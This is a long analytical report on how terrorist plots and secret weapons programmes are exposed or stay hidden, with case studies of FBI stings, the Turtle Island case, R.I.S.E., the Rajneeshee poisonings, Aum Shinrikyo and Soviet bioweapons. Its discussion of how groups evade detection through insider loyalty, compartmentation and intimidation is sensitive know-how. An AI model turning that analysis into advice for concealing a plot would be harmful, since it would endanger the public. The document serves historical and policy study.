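The 36% for surveillance is far above the 1.9% in PIRUS-Plots. Part of the gap must come from the choice of cases, since the FBI concentrated on jihadists after September 2001. Jihadist plots make up 42% of the 316 that the authorities foiled with informants or undercover officers. Definitions probably explain much of the rest, because a plot that a neighbour reported and the FBI then watched for a year could reasonably count as foiled by surveillance. Public records may not settle the matter. Officials keep many details secret to protect their sources and court cases, so the published explanation may leave out whoever first reported the plot.

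### When a lone plotter looks for help

Two-thirds of the jihadist plots in the START study involved one person, but START attributes only 14% of all the plots to "lone wolves". It defines these as people who acted without direct outside guidance and without meeting fellow conspirators or people they took for fellow believers. Most of the people who plotted alone had therefore been in contact with someone else, in some cases someone who worked for the government.

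Plotters who look for a weapon or a skill can't easily tell a sympathiser from an officer. A genuine extremist has good reason to distrust a stranger who proposes an attack, while an informant or undercover officer has every reason to reply, so the people willing to help may include a large share who report to the police. If that share is one in five, a plotter who needs three separate helpers has a 49% chance of approaching at least one informant or officer, even if no one else ever joins the plot. If the share is one in two, the chance is 88%.

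Some people attract attention before they seek help. The FBI noticed Hosam Smadi, whom prosecutors charged with trying to bomb a Dallas skyscraper, because he advocated terrorist attacks online. In PIRUS-Plots, 16% of lone offenders' incidents involved recruiting, but that figure does not cover everyone who looked for a supplier, a teacher or encouragement, so it probably understates how many exposed themselves by seeking help.

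In the START study, 12 of the 19 plots by people classed as true or possible lone wolves (63%) had at least some success, compared with about 13% of other plots. This gap exaggerates how much isolation protects a plotter, because START doesn't count people as lone wolves if they plan an attack alone but then confide in an undercover officer they take for a fellow believer. The definition therefore removes many of the people whom the police caught and leaves those who escaped notice. Lone wolves may also have chosen simpler attacks, which succeed more often.

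Even so, the result suggests that a plotter's need for help matters more than the number of people the court papers eventually name.

### Did informants create some of the plots?

Critics of stings object that some informants helped create the plots they exposed. In START's data, the authorities learned of 61 plots when the plotters first communicated their intent, and stopped 13 of them at that point. They let another 14 continue until there was a full plan, and 12 until the final stage of carrying it out. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied weapons that could not work and waited for the suspect to collect or try to use them, probably to gather enough evidence for a prosecution. But a suspect who reached the final stage with an officer's help might never have done so alone.

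In the Newburgh case of 2009, the authorities charged four men with plotting to attack a synagogue and a National Guard base in New York State. Dahl, writing soon afterwards, lists it among the plots that informants disrupted and says the men were apparently discovered when they tried to recruit an informant at a mosque. But The Intercept's *Longtime Paid FBI Informant Was Instrumental in Terror Case* (2025) reports that the informant had steered the four men, who were poor, into the scheme, and that a federal judge who later granted them compassionate release called it an "FBI-orchestrated conspiracy". If the judge was right, Dahl counted as disrupted a plot that the FBI had organised.

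Informants who work for pay or leniency also have a motive to find plots. Brad Crowder, an activist imprisoned after a 2008 case over plans to use petrol bombs at the Republican National Convention, says he and his friend looked up to the informant and wanted to impress him. Crowder has an obvious interest in blaming the informant, but he and his friend had decided before their arrest not to go through with the plan.

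A conviction does not establish that a plot would have existed without the informant, so the courts have not settled how many plots informants created. Defendants can claim entrapment if the authorities induced them to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. The Intercept reports that this defence rarely succeeds, because courts accept sympathy for a cause or violent talk as evidence that the defendant was already disposed to act.

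Defenders of informants reply that police cannot learn what a secretive group intends without someone inside it. Rick Smith, a former FBI agent, told The Intercept that such sources are essential, but conceded that all of them have "some sort of skin in the game". The Fort Dix case supports the defenders' argument, because the men were already training when the shop worker reported them. Their lawyers still had grounds to attack the informants, one of whom was a convicted felon. A person who tries to set off a fake bomb has also shown a willingness to kill, but the sting can't show whether that person would have found a real bomb, used a gun or a car instead, or given up.

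This uncertainty also affects the success rates. A plot that exists only because of a sting has almost no chance of succeeding, so counting such plots raises the share foiled and lowers the share that succeed. The authorities first discovered roughly 105 of the mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots through informants or undercover officers. If none of those plots would have happened without them, removing all of them would raise the share in which the plotters used a weapon from 28% to 33% and cut the share foiled from 64% to 57%. Some of the 105 would surely have happened anyway, so this adjustment removes too many of them. But it also misses cases in which police heard of a person by other means and an informant then turned loose talk into a plot.

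Stings can also distort the comparison between lone plotters and groups. In a hypothetical set of 100 lone plots and 100 group plots, 30% of each succeed. If officers then run 50 stings against isolated people who would otherwise have done nothing, the success rate for lone plotters falls to 20%, and groups appear to do better although their own rate is unchanged. Something like this may have happened in the American Terrorism Study, where lone offenders succeeded less often than groups. Many of its jihadist offenders acted alone, and the FBI used informants most against jihadists. Stings against groups would have the opposite effect.

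### The Turtle Island case

An alleged bomb plot in southern California shows how hard it can be to tell what part accomplices played in a plot's discovery. *Criminal Complaint* (Thompson, 2025), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the charges, describes four defendants from the Los Angeles area: Audrey Carroll, Zachary Page, Dante Gaffield and Tina Lai. It also mentions two unnamed co-conspirators. All were allegedly involved with the Turtle Island Liberation Front, a small anti-capitalist and anti-government group. An undercover FBI employee and a paid informant who had worked for the FBI since 2021 also attended the group's meetings as apparent comrades. Bloomberg Law's *US Foils New Year’s Eve Bomb Plot in Calif* (2025) reported a fifth arrest, in New Orleans.

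The FBI learned of the plan from the informant. According to Thompson, on 26 November 2025 Carroll, with Page present, gave the informant an eight-page handwritten document that proposed bombing five sites belonging to two companies at midnight on New Year's Eve. The plan called for teams of five people and included blank lines for further targets if enough comrades joined. The group had about six people and would have needed 25 if each target required its own team.

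That shortage gave the organisers a reason to keep inviting people to join. On 7 December, Carroll, Page and Gaffield met the informant and the undercover employee, so two of the five people present were working for the FBI. Carroll offered to make more copies of the plan if Gaffield and the undercover employee wanted to take part, and asked Gaffield whether some of his own comrades would join his team. Page said the FBI was certain to be onto them. The group used an encrypted chat, but the informant passed its messages to investigators.

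On 12 December, sixteen days after the informant received the plan, the four defendants drove to the Mojave Desert, allegedly to build and test explosives. The informant was in one car and the undercover employee in the other. The undercover employee gave a signal when testing seemed imminent, and agents arrested the four before they had assembled a working device.

The complaint does not describe any accomplice reporting the plot. It says that Carroll and Page recruited Gaffield and Lai after the November meeting, when the FBI already had the document. On this account, those two recruits can't have caused the plot's discovery, although watching them gave the FBI more evidence. The organisers exposed the plan by sharing it with someone they wrongly trusted. A lone plotter looking for help could have made the same mistake.

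It remains unclear how the informant came to know the group. The Intercept noted soon after the arrests that the complaint did not explain how the FBI had identified the group or how long the informant had been in contact with it before the plan appeared. The informant and the undercover employee took part in nearly every later stage, including discussions of security. The group had little presence beyond an Instagram page with about 1,000 followers and a few attempts at organising events. The chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles linked the arrests to an executive order by President Trump, which suggests that the government's choice of whom to investigate contributed to the discovery.

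Some evidence suggests that Carroll did not get the idea of violence from an informant. MyNewsLA's *Member of Extremist Group Pleads Guilty to Role in SoCal Bomb Plot* (2026) reports that, according to Gaffield's plea agreement, Carroll told Gaffield, Page and another person in October 2025 that peaceful protest did not work and argued for using petrol bombs against immigration officers. That was a month before the first informant meeting in the complaint. But the informant may have known the group earlier, and Gaffield had an incentive to accept the prosecutors' account. Carroll also told the informant about a notebook of earlier plans that had been delayed or had never happened, which suggests that the ideas were his own but tended not to be carried out.

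It is doubtful that the New Year's Eve plan was a mass-casualty plot. On the drive to the desert, Lai asked whether anyone would be at the targets. Carroll said no, and that they would warn anyone they saw, such as a security guard. A researcher might reasonably class that part of the plan as a property crime. But Carroll and Page had allegedly also discussed attacking immigration agents with pipe bombs early in 2026, and Carroll said this would "take some of them out".

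A grand jury indicted the four on 23 December 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Grand Jury Charges Four Members of Anti-Government Group with Terrorism Felonies* lists charges against all four of supporting terrorists and possessing unregistered firearms. Carroll and Page, who could face life in prison, are also charged with conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction. Fox LA's *2 alleged members of Turtle Island Liberation Front plead not guilty* reported that Carroll, Page and Lai pleaded not guilty in January 2026. Gaffield pleaded guilty on 29 October 2026 to one count of supporting terrorists, which reduced his maximum sentence from 25 years to 15. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. The charges against the other three remain allegations.

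## Two small groups with poisons: Chicago in 1972 and Oregon in 1984

In Chicago in January 1972, two recruits to a small group called R.I.S.E. told the police that its teenage founders planned to infect the city's water supply. Twelve years later, about a dozen members of a religious commune in Oregon made more than 750 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, and none of them told the authorities until the commune's leaders fell out a year afterwards. The Oregon group kept its secret through the attack even though it was larger than R.I.S.E. and so had more people who could have informed.

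### Chicago: a secret that lasted two months

Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, were students at a city college who apparently founded R.I.S.E. in mid-November 1971. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that describes Schwandner's six-page manifesto, in which he argued that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that everyone should die except a few people who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner reportedly wanted eight couples to survive and repopulate the world.

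The founders therefore needed recruits for the world they imagined after the attack, whether or not they needed help with the attack itself. The police believed that recruitment had only just begun and that the group had seven or eight members. According to Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a catalogue of cases compiled at the US National Defense University, two new recruits were apparently alarmed by what the founders intended and went to the police on 16 January 1972. Both had received two injections meant to protect them from the disease and were due a third. The injections may have convinced them that the founders were serious. The police put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and arrested Schwandner and Pera two days later.

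If the seven or eight members included the founders, at least a third of the recruits informed on them within about two months. But the two informants came forward on the same day, so they may have decided together, or one's doubts may have encouraged the other to speak. If so, the simple formula would count one decision as two independent ones.

Other people had encountered the plotters without exposing the plot. The police had arrested Schwandner three times since September for other offences, most recently for burglary on 13 January. Pera had volunteered in a hospital laboratory until staff found him growing cultures unrelated to the hospital's research, destroyed them and made him leave. A hospital spokesman said that Pera had tried to obtain unauthorised chemicals, according to *Poison plot alleged*, a N.Z. Press Association news report from that week. Neither account mentions the hospital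 warning the police. Its staff had seen suspicious preparations but could have taken Pera for an over-eager student, whereas the recruits knew what the cultures were for.

Officials disagreed about how far the plot had got. Carus reports that the police thought the pair were "within a few days" of acting. The city's water commissioner, James Jardine, said there had been no overt act and dismissed it as "all just rumour". Jardine had good reason to reassure the public, and the police needed to justify the two arrests they had just made. Later tests apparently confirmed that the students had dangerous bacteria at the college and in Schwandner's flat, so Jardine was wrong to call it only rumour.

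The plan would probably have failed even if the recruits had not reported it. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, argues that dilution and ordinary water treatment would probably defeat an attack on a city's supply. This is a general judgement rather than a finding about Chicago, however, and Koerner notes that, according to the case study, the pair had cultures that could have done grave damage. The recruits' report certainly stopped two people who had dangerous material and wanted to use it, but it is much less certain that it prevented mass deaths.

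The evidence was never tested at trial. Both men skipped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera later returned and received five years' probation under a plea agreement, but Schwandner never came back. *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) reported that hijackers expelled from Cuba said a prison director had beaten him to death in 1974, although Carus treats his fate as unknown. Much of what is known about R.I.S.E. therefore comes from the police and their two informants.

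### Oregon: a secret that outlasted the attack

The Oregon group followed Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru whose adherents bought a ranch in rural Wasco County in 1981 and built a town there called Rajneeshpuram. Rajneesh lived in near seclusion. Ma Anand Sheela, his chief assistant, ran the commune and met him privately every day.

By 1984 the commune was in conflict with the county government, whose permits it needed for many of its activities. Two of the three county commissioners were hostile to it and faced re-election that November. Sheela planned to bring in thousands of homeless people from other cities, who could register to vote, and to make local voters too ill to go to the polls. In *Apocalypse Here*, McCormack calls the restaurant poisonings of September 1984 in The Dalles, the county seat, a test run for making voters ill. Nobody died. By early October, publicity and legal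 pressure had made it obvious that the group's attempt to take over the county would fail, and the group had abandoned it.

Carus estimates that about a dozen people were involved. At least eleven took part in the planning and at least eight spread the bacteria, so most of the group must have done both. No more than four worked in the laboratory, and some of them may not have known what the work was for. These figures come largely from what former members later told investigators, so they could leave out people nobody named.

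An intensive public health investigation failed to find the cause of the outbreak. Part of the difficulty, according to a training case from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was that investigators could not find any single food that accounted for the illnesses. In a report that gave the first official explanation, an Oregon state official then blamed unsanitary practices by restaurant workers and dismissed the idea of deliberate contamination.

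Some residents suspected the commune from the start and, during the investigation, told health officials about suspicious behaviour by its members in the restaurants. A few of their allegations were very specific. Press accounts suggest that a restaurant employee had noticed David Knapp, the mayor of Rajneeshpuram, near the food. A police car also frightened members when it happened to arrive as they were preparing to contaminate the town's water. Outsiders had therefore seen preparatory acts and reported some of them, as they do in many of the plots that the police stop.

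The tips failed because officials had a more ordinary explanation. Food poisoning is common and deliberate poisoning is extremely rare, so officials reasonably looked at hygiene first. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* says the plotters hoped the outbreak would seem natural. The bitter feud between the commune and the county may also have made the residents' accusations look like prejudice. A single participant could have told investigators which rumours were true.

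Federal prosecutors were investigating the commune for immigration fraud, and Oregon's attorney general was challenging the legal status of its town. McCormack, who covered the commune for *Oregon Magazine*, argues that authority was so divided among levels and branches of government that nobody could deal with the group as a whole. This may explain why officials were slow to confront the commune over offences they knew about, but it does not explain why they missed the poisoning, which was outside the scope of their investigations. After the election plan failed, the plotters drew up a list of enemies to kill, including the federal prosecutor in charge of the immigration case.

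The secret came out when the leadership split. Sheela had rivals in the guru's household, among them his doctor, and in a circle of wealthy followers who could also reach him directly. These two groups were forming alliances by 1984. Sheela fled in September 1985, and on 16 September the guru denounced her at a press conference. Police then raided the commune's medical corporation. Someone had already dismantled the secret laboratory, so investigators depended heavily on former members. By late October they had a statement from Ava Avalos, a laboratory assistant who had taken part, and by mid-November one from Knapp.

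### Why none of the dozen spoke

Explanations for the silence before September 1985 are inferences. Compartmentation explains only part of it. Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the laboratory, asked one of the commune's doctors for advice about poisons, pretending that enemies might use them against the commune. Such deceptions kept the doctor, and probably many others, from learning about the plan. But at least eleven people helped plan the poisonings and knew their purpose, so their silence needs another explanation.

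The most obvious difference from Chicago is how the members had joined. Schwandner and Pera told recent recruits about a plan to kill most of humanity before they had much evidence that the recruits were loyal. One police informant remembered that the E in R.I.S.E. stood for "Extermination". Sheela instead chose people who had already shown their commitment to the commune. Puja had joined in 1979, and Knapp was trusted enough to be mayor. Years of membership give leaders time to see who obeys and give doubters time to leave, so the people who hear about a crime are the ones least likely to object.

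Isolation made reporting harder in Oregon. The commune had its own clinic, laboratory and police force, so members did much of their work with fellow believers and sought much of their help from them. A member with doubts could hardly take them to police who answered to the same leaders, and the commune saw outside authorities as enemies who wanted to close it down. The Chicago recruits lived in an ordinary city, where they could go to the police without giving up their home or betraying everyone they knew. Pera also had to work in other people's laboratories, which is how the hospital noticed him.

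Members were also used to obeying. Carus reports that they had to accept Sheela's decisions or risk expulsion, and that people who worked under Puja feared her. According to Knapp, Sheela also claimed to have the guru's approval, saying he had remarked that it was best not to hurt people, but that they should not worry if a few died. Knapp had a motive to shift responsibility upwards, and he was repeating Sheela's account of a private conversation. Even if she invented the remark, it would have made refusal look like disobedience to the guru.

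Knapp did object once, when Sheela and Puja discussed using a more dangerous disease. He said investigators might trace it to the commune, and Sheela told him not to be so paranoid. The exchange suggests that members could question the practical details of a plan, but it contains no sign that anyone questioned whether to poison people. Members who had taken part also had a selfish reason to keep quiet, because they could go to prison if they confessed.

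The events of September 1985 are the best evidence about which of these pressures kept members silent. They had kept the secret for a year after the attack, but it came out within about two months of Sheela's departure. If guilt or fear of prison had been the main reason for their silence, her departure should have changed little, although a participant who expected others to confess might have hurried to confess first. Obedience to Sheela fits the timing better, because she could no longer expel anyone. But the guru had also publicly turned against her, so a devoted follower could now talk to the police without being disloyal to him. The timing does not show whether members had stayed silent out of fear of Sheela or faith in the guru, but in either case their silence depended on their leaders staying united.

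A group in Minnesota shows how a broken relationship can expose a much smaller plot. Carus describes four anti-tax activists whom juries convicted of offences involving a poison, although an appeals court later said that one of them, Douglas Baker, should have a new trial. In May 1992, Baker's wife, who was presumably as close to him as any accomplice, brought the poison to the authorities and accused him of threatening to kill her with a shotgun. Another person had warned a sheriff's office about the group a year earlier, but the first arrests did not come until August 1994.

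### How much two cases can prove

The Chicago and Oregon cases refute a strict rule that the larger of two groups will be discovered first. The rule also fails when group size is multiplied by time. R.I.S.E. had at most eight members for two months, or 16 person-months of risk. If all twelve Oregon plotters knew of the plan from the spring of 1984, they accumulated about 60 person-months before the September attack and another 144 in the following year.

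The Oregon case does not refute the claim that each additional member tends to raise the risk of exposure. If each person had a 25% chance of exposing the plot, a group of twelve would stay secret about 3% of the time. At 5% per person, it would stay secret about 54% of the time. The Oregon case therefore fits a low individual risk much better, but historians write about it because the plotters carried out their attack. If thirty similar groups had tried and the police had quietly stopped twenty-nine, the one success would be about what the 25% figure predicts. The same selection problem affects the Chicago case, which is well known because two members talked.

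Besides commitment and isolation, the groups differed in their aims and leadership. The Oregon plotters meant to make voters ill for a few days, while R.I.S.E. meant to kill almost everyone. Someone who would help with the first plot might well report the second, and this difference alone could account for the recruits' alarm. The founders of R.I.S.E. were also teenagers with no organisation behind them, whereas Sheela had years of experience in managing people. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

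It is more defensible to say that biological weapons programmes are hard to discover from outside than to say, as Carus does, that "hiding biological weapons programs is easy". Carus bases this claim on Oregon and on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that also kept tight control of its members, but R.I.S.E., which is in the same catalogue, stayed hidden for only two months. Carus also found almost no overlap between the people who had biological agents and those who claimed to have them. Public threats, which help the police to find many other plotters, are therefore a poor guide to this kind of plot, and investigators depend more on someone who knows the secret.

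Nobody knows how many such plots have stayed secret. Carus found 27 confirmed cases of terrorist involvement with biological agents in the twentieth century, and warns that a few more could change the overall picture. Some cases came to light only decades later. The Japanese military reportedly tried to infect members of a League of Nations commission in 1932, and the public first heard of it in 1994.

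## Two large secret weapons programmes: Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union

In February 1989, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo murdered a member who wanted to leave, and six years later it was still able to release nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and Western governments did not learn the scale of its secret programme until an insider defected in 1989. Aum had about a dozen people at its centre, as many as the Oregon plot, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands, so neither secret should have lasted under the simple formula with a 25% risk per person.

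Both programmes also fell well short of what their leaders wanted, partly because of secrecy. A large workforce is hard to keep quiet and hard to coordinate, and the usual ways of keeping people quiet make them harder to coordinate.

### A dozen insiders in a sect of thousands

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Asahara first taught that he could prevent the end of the world, then that only his followers would survive it, and finally that Aum should bring it about. Only about a dozen people in his inner circle personally carried out the killings and released the weapons.

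Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former Aum members, several of whom had been sentenced to death. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo* and revised them for a second edition, whose Japanese version is *オウム真理教* (2012). The prison limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. The account therefore relies heavily on a few cooperative witnesses, especially Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa.

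About 100 followers helped to build and run a factory near Mount Fuji meant to produce sarin, a nerve agent. Most followers outside the inner circle knew little about the weapons work. Those who knew something could believe it was defensive, because Aum's leaders said that enemies were planning to attack the sect with such weapons. Even the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, says he began his work on sarin in 1993 thinking that he was helping to protect the community. He had an obvious motive to say so, but his account fits what other followers heard. Factory workers could still have told a neighbour or the police what they saw, but they had no guilty secret to confess.

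Asahara used a shared secret to hold the insiders together. In September 1988 a follower drowned during religious training, while Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion. Asahara asked his senior followers what to do. Nobody argued against hiding the death, and several of them burned the body. Sanae Ouchi, who watched, was so shaken that she told her brother Toshihiro. She then admitted this to Asahara, who followers believed could read minds. Asahara sent for Toshihiro, who promised to keep quiet. A few months later, Toshihiro was one of five men who strangled Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the drowned man. Taguchi had seen the cover-up and said he wanted to leave Aum.

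At his trial, Ouchi said that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They watched one another, and each assumed that if something were really wrong, somebody else would object. The simple formula leaves out this influence. If a killer acting alone has a 25% chance of giving the crime away, but watching one another cuts the risk to 5% for each member of a group of five, the group's risk is 23%, slightly below the lone killer's.

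Asahara also punished doubt before it could turn into disloyalty. When Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in three murders in November 1989, Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, with videos of sermons playing day and night. Twenty years later, Nakagawa told his interviewers that the experience had built up his trust in Asahara.

### Six years of warnings

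The three murder victims were Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son. Sakamoto was a lawyer for families whose relatives had joined Aum. A magazine had begun a seven-part series on the sect in October 1989, and hundreds of people had telephoned with complaints. Sakamoto had found evidence of fraud and told Aum's representatives on 31 October that he would make it public. Four nights later, six of Asahara's followers broke into Sakamoto's home.

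Relatives found an Aum badge, Sakamoto's untouched wallet and no sign of a burglary. The police therefore had evidence linking the missing family to Aum, which had a motive. They went to question Aum 16 days after the killings, but Asahara and several of the killers had already left for Germany.

One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, soon broke with the sect. In 1990 he ran off with $1.5 million of its money, then demanded part of it from Asahara in return for his silence. Okazaki knew enough to end Aum, but he could not testify openly without confessing to murders that carried the death penalty. Asahara had made sure his followers understood this. A few days after the Sakamoto killings, he called the killers together, and an aide read out the criminal law and the penalty.

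The next opportunity came in October 1990, when police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the village of Namino. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming, so they dismantled the plant and removed every trace of their biological work. The three spent about 50 days in custody, and the court cases and quarrels with the villagers took up much of the leadership's time. The programme stalled because the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves.

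Aum revived it in 1992. The following summer, neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo, where members were releasing what they hoped was a biological weapon. The police took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Aum moved the work to its rural headquarters at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji.

On 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule in a case involving the sect. Eight people died and about 200 were injured. Police found weedkiller in the home of one of the victims and focused their investigation on that person. In July, people living near the Kamikuishiki site complained of strange smells. After a second leak in November, police tested the soil outside and found chemical traces of sarin production.

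By then, Aum was also attacking people it saw as traitors or enemies. In December 1994 its members injured an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five defectors. Ten days later they killed Tadahito Hamaguchi, a 28-year-old office worker they suspected of being a police informant. Anyone who thought about leaving or informing had reason to expect to be attacked too.

The press reported the soil tests on 1 January 1995, and Aum's leaders hurriedly destroyed their chemicals and put a statue of the Buddha at the factory entrance. Aum later found out that the police were planning to raid its buildings on 22 March, and on 18 March its leaders planned the subway attack, aiming at the lines that ran near police headquarters. Five men released the sarin two days later, during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died, and about 6,000 went to hospital.

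### Why the police came so late

Most of these warnings were physical traces such as a badge, a smell or contaminated soil. None of the insiders went to the police in time, although one broke away and another wanted to. The simple formula treats exposure as a single event that ends the plot. Aum was partially exposed several times, and the authorities still had to interpret each exposure and act on it.

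Suppose each of twelve insiders has a 25% chance of giving something away, but the authorities follow up only one slip in ten. Each person's effective risk is 2.5%, and the group's risk of being stopped falls from 97% to 26%. The example is too simple, because police who have dismissed an organisation once may find it easier to do so again. But it shows how a group can leave many signs over six years without the police stopping it.

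One obstacle for the police was that Japan had no law against making poison gas, so they could not prosecute on the basis of the traces in the soil. They needed to link Aum to a particular murder, assault or kidnapping, and were able to carry out the March raid once a fingerprint connected a member to a kidnapping. If producing nerve agents had been illegal, they might have been able to act four months earlier.

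Aum was also quick to claim religious persecution. The Tokyo government at first refused to recognise it as a religion because parents of young followers objected. Members confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the government gave in in August 1989. Recognition brought tax benefits and legal protection against state interference. Danzig and colleagues add that Japan's police were divided and passive, and that few people at the time worried about terrorism. The police had never dealt with a religious group that made nerve gas, so a householder with weedkiller may have seemed a more plausible suspect in Matsumoto.

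Police pressure nevertheless disrupted Aum whenever its leaders felt it, even if the police were investigating something else. The arrests over land fraud halted the weapons work, although the police did not know about it. The press report of January 1995 led Aum to destroy its better sarin, so the subway attackers used a batch made in two days that was about half as strong as the one used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the attack could have killed many more people if Aum had kept its earlier stock.

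The planned police raid prompted Aum to attack at once. Asahara had already ordered indiscriminate attacks in 1990 and 1993, so the police should not be blamed for this one. But detecting a group that already has a weapon is dangerous if the group learns of a raid in advance.

### Rank, haste and failed weapons

Aum relied on insiders, which protected its secrets but deprived it of skilled people. Its leaders chose whoever seemed the closest match among the followers they trusted, whereas a company or government can advertise for specialists. They put Seiichi Endo in charge of the biological programme, which worked with bacteria, although he had trained in virology. Danzig and colleagues attribute his position largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money.

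Endo's high rank kept his programme going despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya, a far more capable scientist, had little authority. He says that when he objected to a colleague's inferior method in April 1994, Hideo Murai, who ran Aum's science projects, scolded him and made him accept it. Murai also designed a vehicle for an attack and overruled a subordinate who warned that it would catch fire. The vehicle caught fire during an attempt to kill a rival religious leader in December 1993, and the driver nearly died of poisoning.

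Aum feared discovery, so it built equipment that it could have bought, and the equipment kept breaking down. Asahara made this worse by demanding attacks at short notice. When a biological attack harmed nobody, Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others suspected the bacteria. An independent expert could have settled the argument, but Aum could not consult one without revealing what it was doing.

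All of Aum's biological attacks failed. Several members accidentally inhaled the material, and another nearly drowned after falling into a tank of it, but none of them fell ill. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained organisms that could do serious harm. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the group had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and concludes that killing on a large scale with biological agents may be much harder than many people claim. The failures led Asahara to suspect that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

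Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the same leaders ran the chemical programme just as secretly, and it killed people. Danzig argues that a trained chemist can get further by reading. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the launch of the study, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study. People learn this kind of practical skill, called tacit knowledge, by doing and from colleagues, so excluding outsiders would most hurt a project that depends on it.

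Bleek also warns against taking too much comfort from Aum's failures, since many of them came from bungling that a more competent group might avoid. Aum also kept correcting its mistakes. Nakagawa believes Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few years, although accidents had forced the factory to stop work in December 1994.

### How the Soviet Union kept its programme hidden

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the government was starting a huge expansion just as it signed the treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspection system, so nobody had a right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

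Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency set up in the 1970s that claimed to serve civilian purposes. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of working there, Alibek describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. He says nearly every important part of the government had a role, including the defence, agriculture and health ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* says Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians. Estimates that include support staff, factories and military sites reach tens of thousands of people.

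The programme's worst accident nearly exposed it. In 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological weapons facility. Soviet officials covered up the cause by blaming tainted meat, although the government had every reason to suspect that it was responsible. Officials in Oregon also gave the wrong cause when restaurant customers fell ill five years later, but they blamed poor hygiene by mistake. The Soviet government also controlled the press, the hospitals and access to the city. The CIA attributed the outbreak to weapons research but could not prove it.

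Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). A biographical article, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, reports that he told his British handlers, "I couldn't sleep at night, thinking about what we were doing." He began planning to defect in 1988, but the authorities did not let him travel abroad until 1989. He defected to Britain that October. If this account is right, travel restrictions kept the programme secret for about a year after the director of a major institute had stopped being loyal.

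Pasechnik told Western officials that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, who had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988, followed in the autumn of 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet state that had enforced his silence.

The programme was therefore only partly hidden before 1989, since Western governments had suspected it for years but did not know how large it was. Its exposure did not end it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published internal documents showing that the Soviet leadership debated how to continue the cover-up. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) recounts that the Kremlin went on rebuffing British and American protests after Pasechnik's defection. The public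 heard even less. The Spectator (1993) said that no British newspaper had named Pasechnik until it did so in January of that year. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the Defence Ministry's part of the programme as larger and more important than Biopreparat's, and still unknown in the open literature.

If 30,000 people had known the secret, the simple formula would give the programme an even chance of keeping it only if each person's risk of exposing it was about one in 43,000. Loyalty can hardly explain a risk that low. Many employees presumably knew only their own task and the civilian cover story, and those who knew more had almost nobody useful to tell. A member of Aum could have gone to the police, even if they were slow to respond, but a Soviet scientist who went to the authorities would have been telling the people who ran the programme. Only a foreign government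 was likely to act on the information, and the Soviet state decided who could meet foreigners.

The Soviet state also funded the programme and gave its scientists legitimate careers. They could tell themselves that they were defending their country, and few of them ever had to harm anyone. Aum organised itself like a state in 1994, giving its leaders titles such as minister of health and minister of science, but it could not close a border or lawfully jail a critic. It kept people quiet by confining and killing them, and each murder left evidence, angry relatives and more people with something to confess.

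### How secrecy blocks the sharing of skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), and in a 2014 book of the same name, that secrecy also makes weapons programmes less effective. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. She disputes the common belief that a group with biological materials, equipment and published papers has most of what it needs.

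Her argument starts from the unpredictability of living organisms. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced scientist does when something goes wrong, sometimes because the scientist does not notice doing it. A newcomer needs long practice to learn these skills, usually beside someone who already has them. A large project also depends on what she calls communal knowledge, which no single member of a team fully possesses and which can disappear when the team breaks up. In the early 2000s, the US government had trouble remaking a material for its Trident missile warheads because many of the specialists had retired.

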